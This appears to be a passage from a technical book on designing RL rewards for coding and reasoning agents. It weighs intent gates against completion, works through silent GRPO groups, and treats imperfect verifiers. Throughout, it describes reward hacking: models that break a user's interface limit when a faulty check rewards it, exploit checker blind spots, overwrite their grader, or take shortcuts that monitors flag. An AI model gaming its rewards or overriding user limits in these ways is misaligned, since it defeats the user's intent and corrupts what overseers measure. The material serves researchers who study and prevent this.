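Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, each response earns 1 with probability $q$, and the $G$ responses in a group are independent. All of them succeed with probability $q^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-q)^G$. As *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) and several other papers note, the chance of a silent group is therefore

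$$P(\text{silent}) = q^G + (1-q)^G$$

This is lowest when $q$ is one half and approaches 1 as $q$ nears 0 or 1.

Suppose each attempt at a hard bug has a 30% chance of leaving the interface alone and, independently, a 30% chance of fixing the bug. If the reward depends on only one of these, $0.3^8 + 0.7^8$, or about 6%, of groups of eight give no learning signal because all their attempts get the same reward. The plain gate and the product require both, which happens in only 9% of attempts, so $0.09^8 + 0.91^8$, or about 47%, of groups give no signal. In nearly all of these groups, no attempt met both requirements.

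| Reward | Silent groups, 30% chance on each term | Silent groups, 10% chance on each term |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alone, or completion alone | 5.8% | 43.0% |
| Plain gate or product | 47.0% | 92.3% |
| $I(1+T)$ or $T(1+I)$ | 5.8% | 43.0% |
| $I + T$ | 0.4% | 18.5% |
| $2I + T$, or lexicographic ranks | 0.3% | 18.5% |

The sum $I + T$ gives no learning signal only when all eight attempts have the same total. The signal it recovers comes from groups in which no attempt met both requirements. In those groups, it encourages B, which breaks the interface, as much as C, which respects it. $I(1+T)$ recovers most of that signal at the 30% rates and encourages only C.

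Giving partial credit to attempts that pass the gate also helps. Surge AI's reward, for example, gives credit for the share of requested checks passed. If 80% of attempts pass at least one check, about 11% of groups are silent instead of 47%, and B still gets no reward. The share of silent groups can't fall below 5.8%, because partial credit for completion doesn't help a group in which every attempt changed the interface.

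The 47% depends on the two outcomes being independent. If changing the interface makes a bug easier to fix, fewer attempts will both fix the bug and leave the interface unchanged. If 5% of attempts do both instead of 9%, 66% of groups are silent. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces more silent groups than its average success rate suggests, because the silent fraction is a convex function of the success rate. If half the tasks are impossible and the model succeeds on the rest 18% of the time, the average is still 9%, but 60% of groups are silent.

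Measured rates of silent groups are often this high. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups in one run, of which 69.25% were silent. Every response failed in 54.75% of the groups, and every response passed in 14.50%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups were silent at the worst point of training. It also derives the success rate below which most groups are silent, which is about 8.3% for groups of eight. If a reward requires two independent, equally likely successes, the combined rate falls below that threshold when each success has a probability below about 29%.

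### What silence costs

Researchers disagree about how much silent groups matter. *Beyond Variance* (2026) argues that they can be frequent without doing harm, since the algorithm just skips an update. But many recipes include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and *ExTra* (2026) shows that when all the rewards are equal, only this penalty changes the model. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) warn that when every response in a group fails, the penalty can make the model drift or unlearn on hard problems. Both views can be right, depending on how strong the penalty is.

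Even without such a penalty, the developer spends compute on responses that provide no learning signal. At the 30% rates, the plain gate needs about 1.8 times as many groups as $I(1+T)$ to get the same number with a signal, and at 10% it needs more than seven times as many. For a coding agent, each group without a signal uses up eight long working sessions.

A model can still learn when most training steps provide no signal. Verma describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics in which about 70% of steps showed a reward and a loss of exactly zero. On the other steps the average reward was 0.48, and the model was improving steadily, although the run had looked so broken that Verma drafted an order to stop it.

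Verma recommends logging the share of silent groups from the start, and counting groups where every attempt failed separately from groups where every attempt passed. With an intent gate, a developer should also record why the attempts failed, because a group where every attempt breaks the limit needs a different remedy from one where every attempt stays within it but none finishes the task.

### Paying failed runs

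The simplest remedy is to reward partial success, and its effect on the priority depends on which failures earn a reward. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a coding agent whose rule-based reward has three tiers.

1. **Core task score.** The agent earns this only if every test of the requested fix and every test of existing behavior passes. It has the highest weight.
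2. **Behavior penalties.** These apply to successful and failed runs alike. They cover faults such as repetitive text, malformed tool calls and temporary files left behind.
3. **Incentives for failed runs.** A failed run can still earn something for finding the relevant files and for passing some of the tests.

The file-search reward is an $F_2$ score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of retrieved files that are relevant) with recall $R$ (the share of relevant files retrieved) and gives recall more weight:

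$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

If two files are relevant, an agent that retrieves both along with eight irrelevant ones scores 0.56, the same as an agent that retrieves one of the two and nothing else.

The report describes the third tier in two ways, which differ in whether they protect existing behavior. In the main text, a failed run earns reward for passing any subset of either kind of test. A summary table instead describes progress "without introducing regressions", meaning without breaking anything that worked before. The first rule rewards a run for fixing the bug even if it breaks an existing feature. It also rewards an agent that edits nothing, because that agent passes every test of existing behavior. Under the second rule, the run that broke a feature earns nothing from the tests.

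The report gives no numerical weights. Giving the core score the highest weight isn't enough to ensure that a success outscores a failure. If the core score were worth 1 and the two incentives 0.6 each, a near miss that found all the right files could earn more than a complete fix. The incentives have to add up to less than the core score, with some margin for the penalties.

The silent-group formula doesn't directly apply to KAT-Coder-V2.5, which was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization rather than GRPO. The team still added the third tier because failed runs often earned zero and gave the model little to learn from. The model solved 65.2% of SWE-Bench Pro, but the KAT-Coder report includes no training run without the incentives, so their contribution is unknown.

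A developer who puts intent first can give partial reward only to the failed runs that kept the user's limit, as R3S does by giving 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right language. In the example with 30% chances, this partial reward provides a learning signal in 88% of the groups that have none under the plain gate.

### Process scores as a fallback

VeriGate leaves the main reward alone and uses a second signal only when the first is silent. The main reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. The second comes from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. For each group, the method does one of three things:

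- If some answers are right and some are wrong, it runs ordinary GRPO on the verifier's rewards.
- If every answer is wrong, it uses the step scores.
- If every answer is right, it does nothing, because the model has already solved the problem.

When it uses the step scores, it adds up the scores from each step to the end of the response. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in response $i$, and the response has $S_i$ steps, then step $j$ gets

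$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

It then subtracts the group average from each of these sums and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a step gets the resulting advantage, so a step gets credit for leading to good later steps. Raising or rescaling all the sums for a problem by the same amount doesn't change the advantages, which blocks one way of gaming the process model.

Because the formula sums step scores, it still favors longer solutions unless something else limits their length. If step scores run from 0 to 1, a response with ten mediocre steps at 0.5 starts with a sum of 5, while one with four good steps at 0.9 starts with 3.6.

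Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model. On DAPO-MATH, a hard set of problems, the 7B model earned no reward on 79.2% of problems before training and on 77.5% after one pass of ordinary GRPO. But the process model's scores matched correctness much less well on DAPO-MATH than on easier problems, so the fallback is needed most often on the problems where its scores are least reliable.

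The step scores are never weighed against the verifier's reward, so they can't rank a wrong answer above a right one. That guarantee is weaker when the main reward requires both intent and completion, because a group with no reward can then contain B, C and D, and the fallback ranks them. At the 30% rates, 88% of groups with no reward contain at least one B. If the fallback scores only progress on the repair, it will tend to encourage B, and the reward will prioritize completion over intent in nearly half of all groups. The fallback should score intent first, or give progress credit only to attempts that respected the limit.

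The same caution applies to methods that get a signal from the model's own uncertainty, such as RL-ZVP. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes how it builds advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. This keeps training going, but that uncertainty doesn't directly show whether the agent respected the user's limit.

### Gates that tighten during training

For agents that carry out long tasks on websites, such as filling in and submitting a form, Verma suggests starting with a soft gate and hardening it once the model sometimes succeeds. A hard gate on submission gives no credit for efficiency or a sensible path until the agent submits something, so early in training it may give none at all. Verma keeps penalties for unsafe actions, malformed commands and loops outside the gate, so they apply to failed runs too.

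For an intent gate, the direction of the softening matters. A developer could start with either of these:

$$R = T\,\bigl(1 - \lambda(1 - I)\bigr), \qquad R = I\,\bigl(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,T\bigr)$$

Both schemes become the plain gate, the first as $\lambda$ rises to 1 and the second as $\varepsilon$ falls to 0, and both leave 5.8% of groups without a learning signal in the 30% example. The second puts intent first throughout training, whereas the first puts completion first until it becomes the gate. Under the first, the model therefore spends its early training learning to finish tasks by breaking the user's limits, and later training has to undo the habit.

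A gradual schedule may also be less gradual in effect than it looks. In a group with no complete success, the second formula's rewards are $\varepsilon$ and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\varepsilon$, as it does any small weight. Unless the algorithm skips this division, the $\varepsilon$ reward keeps its full effect in such groups until the developer removes it.

### Verma's search agent

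Verma compares several versions of a gate in experiments with a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent's reward has five terms. The main one, F1, measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. Another rewards answers that the retrieved text supports. The other three penalize using many tool calls, repeating similar searches and issuing malformed commands.

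At first, Verma added all five reward terms with fixed weights. By about step 1,000 the training score was around 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum response length only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

The replacement was a gate that opens as the answer improves:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \cdot (\text{the other four terms}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

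The multiplier $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma combined this adaptive gate with Clip-Cov, which restricts updates on the tokens where the model is losing variety fastest. The table shows the results of changing one part at a time and how strong Verma considers the evidence.

| Change | What happened | Verma's rating |
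|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed and searched excessively; stopped around step 600 | Strong |
| No gate, all terms added | Survived, but did worse and declined | Strong |
| Fixed gate | Worst of these first four | Strong |
| No Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy swung and multi-step questions suffered | Strong |
| No reward for supported answers | Ran out of memory around step 618 | Moderate |
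| No penalty for tool calls | Paused around step 250 | Weak |
| No penalty for repeated searches | Not yet run | Pending |

Verma concludes from the first four that a gate improves how well the model learns but isn't what keeps a run from failing, and that an adaptive gate matters more than the size of the penalties.

The word "strong" seems generous, because the comparison gives no accuracy figures and mentions no repeat runs. Elsewhere in the book, Verma calculates that detecting a 5-point difference would take about 16 runs of each version, given how much results varied between runs. Two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, also gave different scores, 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma considers the model's top ranking settled, but not its score.

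The fixed gate is hard to interpret too. If it multiplies the other four terms by the same constant for every answer, the reward is still a weighted sum. "Fixed gate" and "no gate" would then differ only in their weights, and comparing them would provide little evidence about gating.

The experiment gates on correctness, so it can't show that an intent gate would work. The same arithmetic would apply to an intent gate, including the risk that every response in a group fails it. Verma's gate could help because F1 gives partial credit, which kept the gate at least slightly open for many responses. A check on whether the interface changed is pass-or-fail, so applying a smooth function to its result would not create partial credit.

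Using the same formula for intent would also reward the wrong behavior. It was safe to reward the search agent for correctness alone because correctness was the hard term, but intent is often the easy term for a coding agent. With $I$ in place of F1 and $T$ behind the gate, an agent that edits nothing gets a reward of 1, and one that fixes the bug and leaves the interface alone gets only 1.73. If a real attempt leaves the interface alone 80% of the time, it has to succeed more than about 34% of the time to average a higher reward than doing nothing.

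Verma's advice to keep safety penalties outside the gate is more useful for user limits, because an agent that deletes a user's files should lose reward whether or not it finishes the task.

### Choosing tasks instead of loosening the gate

A defender of strict gates can blame silent groups on the tasks rather than the reward. If the model earns the full reward on some attempts at every training task, few groups are silent and the gate doesn't need to change. For correctness rewards, Verma similarly advises trying a sample of tasks first and preferring those on which the model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. At a 20% success rate, 17% of groups of eight are silent.

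A developer can also discard silent groups as they appear. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this by sampling more prompts until the batch is full of groups whose responses received different rewards. This doesn't change the reward, so it leaves the priority intact, but generating the discarded responses still takes compute. Filling a batch requires sampling about 1.9 groups for each useful one at the 30% rates and about 13 at the 10% rates.

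Larger groups also help. At the 30% rates, the plain gate gives no learning signal in 22% of groups of 16 responses and 0.2% of groups of 64. One group of 16 wastes fewer responses than two groups of eight, but the model then sees half as many tasks.

This reply is persuasive when the model can already satisfy both terms at once on enough tasks. It is also a good reason not to switch to a sum just because many groups are silent. But a strict gate makes suitable tasks harder to find. For two independent terms to succeed together 20% of the time, each has to succeed about 45% of the time. And a silent group doesn't always mean the factors are too hard to satisfy together. In the video-fraud task, the product gave the model no signal about classes whenever the model missed the right moment.

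Filtering tasks by difficulty can also remove those that matter most for teaching the model to respect the user's intent. Suppose the user rules out changes to the interface, but the model can fix the bug only by changing it. Under the plain gate, no group gives a learning signal, so the filter drops the task. The remaining tasks are ones where the model can easily fix the bug within the user's limits, so it gets little practice at respecting limits that make the fix harder. *EP-GRPO* describes MT-GRPO, a method for a related problem, which preserves the planned mix of tasks when some kinds produce far more groups without a signal than others, but can't help with a task on which no group gives a signal.

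Hints can keep some of these tasks useful for training. The KAT-Coder team gave its agent hints about what to inspect, without revealing the solution, and the pass rate on tasks it had never solved rose to roughly 20%. The team then used versions of the successful sessions without the hints as training examples. When hints don't work either, a small reward for staying within the limit still lets the model learn something from the task.

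## What happens when the intent check is wrong

If the check behind a gate on intent sometimes passes responses that broke the user's limit, and breaking the limit makes the task much easier, then breaking the limit can get a higher average reward than keeping it.

### How a gate can reward the violation

Suppose attempts to fix a bug succeed 90% of the time if they change the public interface and 5% of the time if they don't. The intent check, which should pass only responses that leave the interface unchanged, passes 90% of those responses and 10% of the others. Assume also that, within each group, the check's verdict is independent of whether the fix works.

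The plain gate pays 1 when the repair works and the check passes it, so the average rewards are

$$\text{violating: } 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09, \qquad \text{respectful: } 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.045$$

The violating route earns twice as much as the compliant one. If the agent tries both routes equally often, two of every three rewarded attempts break the limit. With a perfect check, the violating route would earn nothing.

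Under the sum $wI + T$, the violating route earns $0.1w + 0.9$ and the respectful route earns $0.9w + 0.05$. The respectful route earns more when $0.8w > 0.85$, that is, when $w$ exceeds about 1.06.

More generally, let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of respectful and violating responses that the check passes, and let $s_R$ and $s_V$ be the success rates of the two routes. The respectful route earns more if

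$$\text{gate: } \frac{a}{b} > \frac{s_V}{s_R}, \qquad \text{sum: } w\,(a-b) > s_V - s_R$$

Under the gate, which route earns more depends on ratios. The check is 9 times as likely to pass a respectful response as a violating one, but the violating route is 18 times as likely to succeed, so it earns more. As the respectful route gets harder, the second ratio grows without limit, so any check that passes some violations eventually fails to protect the user. Under the sum, the result depends on differences instead, and two success rates can't differ by more than 1. With this check, any weight above 1.25 therefore favors the respectful route, however hard it is. However, the sum also gives $0.9w$ to an agent that edits nothing, almost as much as it gives one that attempts the respectful repair.

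The gate result assumes that the check's misses are independent of the test result. If the check missed only violations that failed the test, the violating route would earn nothing. If it missed only violations that passed, the route would earn 0.10. The sum result doesn't need this assumption, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with an unreliable checker and finds that the direction of learning depends on $J$, the share of good responses the checker passes minus the share of bad ones. The model improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. The interface check has a $J$ of 0.8, but training uses the gate's reward, not the check's verdict. As a signal of respect for the limit, that reward has a $J$ of $0.045 - 0.09 = -0.045$. The model could still improve if it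 learned to repeat its rare repairs that respect the limit, since those earn 0.9 on average. But across many different bugs, it can learn which route to take much more easily than how to make the hard route succeed.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models are more likely to cheat when legitimate reward is scarce. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, by Wu and Tang, a model could overwrite the program that graded it, and this kind of hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

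The table gives the average rewards for both routes under several formulas.

| Formula | Violating route | Respectful route |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gate or product, $I \cdot T$ | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| $T(1+I)$ | 0.99 | 0.095 |
| $I + T$ | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| $2I + T$ | 1.10 | 1.85 |
| $I(0.1 + 0.9T)$ | 0.091 | 0.131 |
| $I(1+T)$ | 0.19 | 0.945 |

Adding a small reward for keeping the limit is enough to correct the gate. With $I(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)T)$, the route that keeps the limit has the higher expected reward once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.053. The developer can also keep the plain gate and choose easier tasks or give hints, since the plain gate favors that route once it succeeds more than 10% of the time.

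A product of graded scores can have the same problem even if the judge never misses a violation, because a low but nonzero score for a serious violation has the same effect on the average reward as a gate that sometimes lets the violation through. If the judge gives every violating response 0.1 and every respectful one 0.9, the average rewards are again 0.09 and 0.045.

### When the check rejects good work

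Suppose instead that the check wrongly fails response A, which fixed the bug and left the interface alone. Under a gate, A's reward drops from 1 to 0, the same as D's, which did neither. Under $I + T$, it drops from 2 to 1, so A ties with B and C but still beats D. Under a product with a graded judge, the drop depends on the size of the error. If the judge gives A 0.7 instead of 1, A keeps 70% of its reward. If the judge gives A zero, A loses all of its reward, as it does under the gate.

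The gate and the product therefore lose some of the signal about completion when the intent check is too strict, while the sum keeps it. The difference grows when a gate requires many rules to pass at once. Suppose an agent obeys all 25 rules of a coding job, and the check judges each rule correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. A gate that requires every rule to pass rejects this work about 40% of the time. If $I$ is the share of rules passed, the same errors lower the reward by about 2% on average under a product, and lower only the intent term by 2% under a sum. But averaging also weakens the veto, because a response that breaks one rule still scores 0.96.

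A stricter check can still be better for a gate. Suppose the developer tightens the interface check so that it passes only 60% of respectful responses but also only 2% of violating ones. Under the gate, the respectful route then earns more than the violating route, 0.03 against 0.018. The sum becomes harder to set, because $J$ falls from 0.8 to 0.58 and the intent weight must exceed about 1.47. The stricter check also makes silent groups more common under the gate. If all eight attempts in a group take the respectful route, the chance that at least one earns a reward falls from 31% to 22%.

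Experiments also suggest that wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi compare two programming runs by Rad and colleagues, both with a $J$ of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. With accurate rewards, it scored 20.8.

### How real checks fail

Programs that compare answers tend to reject too many correct ones, while judge models tend to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Both tendencies have exceptions. For example, a program that tests only a proxy for the real goal can accept a lot of bad work.

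Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, designed a reward around both kinds of error. They wanted a model that reasons in Cantonese, written in traditional characters. Their reward is

$$R = m \cdot g \cdot (0.5\,T + 0.5\,Q)$$

where $T$ is success at the task, $Q$ averages three measures of the reasoning and its length, $g$ is a pass-or-fail format gate and $m$ is a multiplier from 0 to 1 for language and script.

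The gate requires exactly one non-empty block of reasoning at the start of the response. After an earlier stage of training, the smaller of the team's two models wrote no reasoning in 64.5% of its responses to 60,850 prompts. A test for non-empty text alone would let such a model pass by writing "none", so the gate also rejects a list of placeholders, including "blank", "na" and "no reasoning". The list covers only the placeholders the team thought of, and they didn't train a model without it, so its effect is unknown.

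The multiplier is softer because its checks are less reliable. The team compiled its list of simplified characters by hand, and the list can flag legitimate text. The script score therefore stays at 1 until a response contains at least two listed characters and these make up more than 5% of its Chinese characters. The score then falls steadily, reaching zero at 20%. A response that the language classifier labels as Mandarin-style written Chinese keeps a tenth of its score, which limits the damage if the label is wrong.

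Language still has strong priority despite this leniency. A perfect answer in written Chinese earns at most 0.1, while a wrong answer in Cantonese can earn 0.5. If the team had averaged language into $Q$ as a fourth measure, using the wrong language would have removed only an eighth of the total reward. By the end of training, the smaller model's language multiplier was close to 1 on five of six kinds of task, but it peaked at 0.76 on programming. The team had no comparison run with an additive language term.

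Tests of task success can also undermine an intent gate. *The Verification Horizon* describes coding tasks in which the tests check something unrelated to the instruction, or expect output that includes the original programmer's spelling mistake. If the tests require an interface change made in the original fix, an agent that follows a user's instruction to leave the interface alone will fail them. This lowers the agent's measured success rate and makes violating the instruction look even better.

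The Qwen Team built a judge that explores each task's code and decides whether the instruction is clear and the tests match it. Against human labels, the best version had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% on whether the tests matched, so about a quarter of its positive verdicts were wrong. Training on the filtered tasks still improved results on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and left them about the same on a third, SWE-bench Verified. Poor-quality tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved, so a task that produces only silent groups may be broken rather than hard.

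### Random errors and blind spots

Models can learn well even when a check makes many random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8B model on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results. When they reversed the results for a whole group at once, the final score stayed within one percentage point of normal training at error rates of up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses, about three points at the 20% rate.

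Reversing a whole group's results also reverses all its advantages. With an error rate of $p$, the average advantage is therefore $1 - 2p$ times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign when $p$ is below one half. Errors on individual responses can also change their ranking within the group, and they lowered the best score more. At a 10% error rate, that score averaged 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors, compared with 0.900 with accurate tests.

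Real checkers' errors are often systematic and correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on responses to the same prompt, across about 25,000 groups of responses from a 1.5B model. Differences in prompt difficulty may explain part of this correlation, but a checker can also have a blind spot, a kind of bad response that it always passes.

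Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built blind spots into a checker for arithmetic problems. In one experiment, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the checker instead accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model mostly kept solving the problems, and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the word and whether responses containing it tended to be correct. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, since training could collapse even when that rate was very low.

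Systematic rejections were less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both still learned arithmetic, but an intent check with this fault would teach a model to do something the user never asked for.

The errors behind the 10% rate in the interface example could also be systematic. The check might compare function names but not optional inputs, so that it catches most violations but always passes response B, which dropped the discount option. An agent that learns to violate the limit only in this way gets $I = 1$ every time and succeeds at the task 90% of the time. It then scores higher than the respectful route under every formula in the table, and raising the weight on intent only increases its lead, so the developer has to repair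 the check.

Models don't always exploit such errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5B model on programming tasks with their original tests, about three per task, and trained the same model again with about 100 extra tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward didn't grow over 400 training steps. One likely reason is that the gaps in the tests varied from task to task, so there was no single trick to learn. An agent can reuse the habit of changing an interface on many tasks, so this result is only weak reassurance for an intent gate.

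### Training with imperfect judges

Judge models are a harder case because the trained model can learn to produce outputs they wrongly accept. Plesner and colleagues replaced their programming tests with a judge that predicted the results. With a 30B judge, the model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each comparison is a single run. A larger judge also isn't always much better, as IFDecorator's small judge reduced hacking almost as much as its large one.

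Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. They then compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models.

| Training judge | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Wrong share of newly passed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
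| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |

The first two columns are shares of all verdicts, measured before training, so the weaker judge wrongly passes more than 10.3% of the criteria that an answer doesn't meet. The last column counts a newly passed criterion as wrong only if all three stronger models reject it. Under the weaker judge, most of the model's apparent improvement late in training was not real.

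About a third of the wrong passes across all the runs came from criteria with several parts, where the judge gave a pass although only some of the parts were met. Splitting a question such as "Did the agent fix the bug without changing the interface?" into two is therefore safer, and a program can check whether the interface changed.

A sum of reward terms isn't necessarily safer when the judge is weak. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4B model on medical questions with a weighted sum of many criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It wrote long answers that collected many easy points and buried the important advice. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only if all its criteria were met, recovered about a third of the loss.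 A fuller version that also cancelled a group's credit for listed failures reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model.

Grouping criteria has the same limitation as any product. If the criteria are independent, improving one raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that all the others in its group are met, so improving intent adherence adds little on tasks the agent rarely completes.

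### Correcting the check during training

A developer can use an expensive but accurate check on only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one on every tenth step largely prevented accuracy from leveling off early, while preventing the collapse caused by "python" took an accurate check on every second step. In most cases the model still learned to include whatever the faulty checker rewarded, but it also solved the problems.

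The Qwen Team updated its check as the model changed. A monitor penalized shortcuts it found in each coding session, and a reviewing agent regularly searched recent sessions for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. On average, the model passed 60.5% of tasks without a flagged shortcut, about 20 percentage points more than in the unmonitored run, and passes with a flagged shortcut fell to 0.6%. The total pass rate was about 8 points lower, so a developer who looked only at test results would have wrongly chosen the unmonitored model. This monitor also supplied the final counts, so a pass that used a shortcut the monitor couldn't recognize would have counted as clean.
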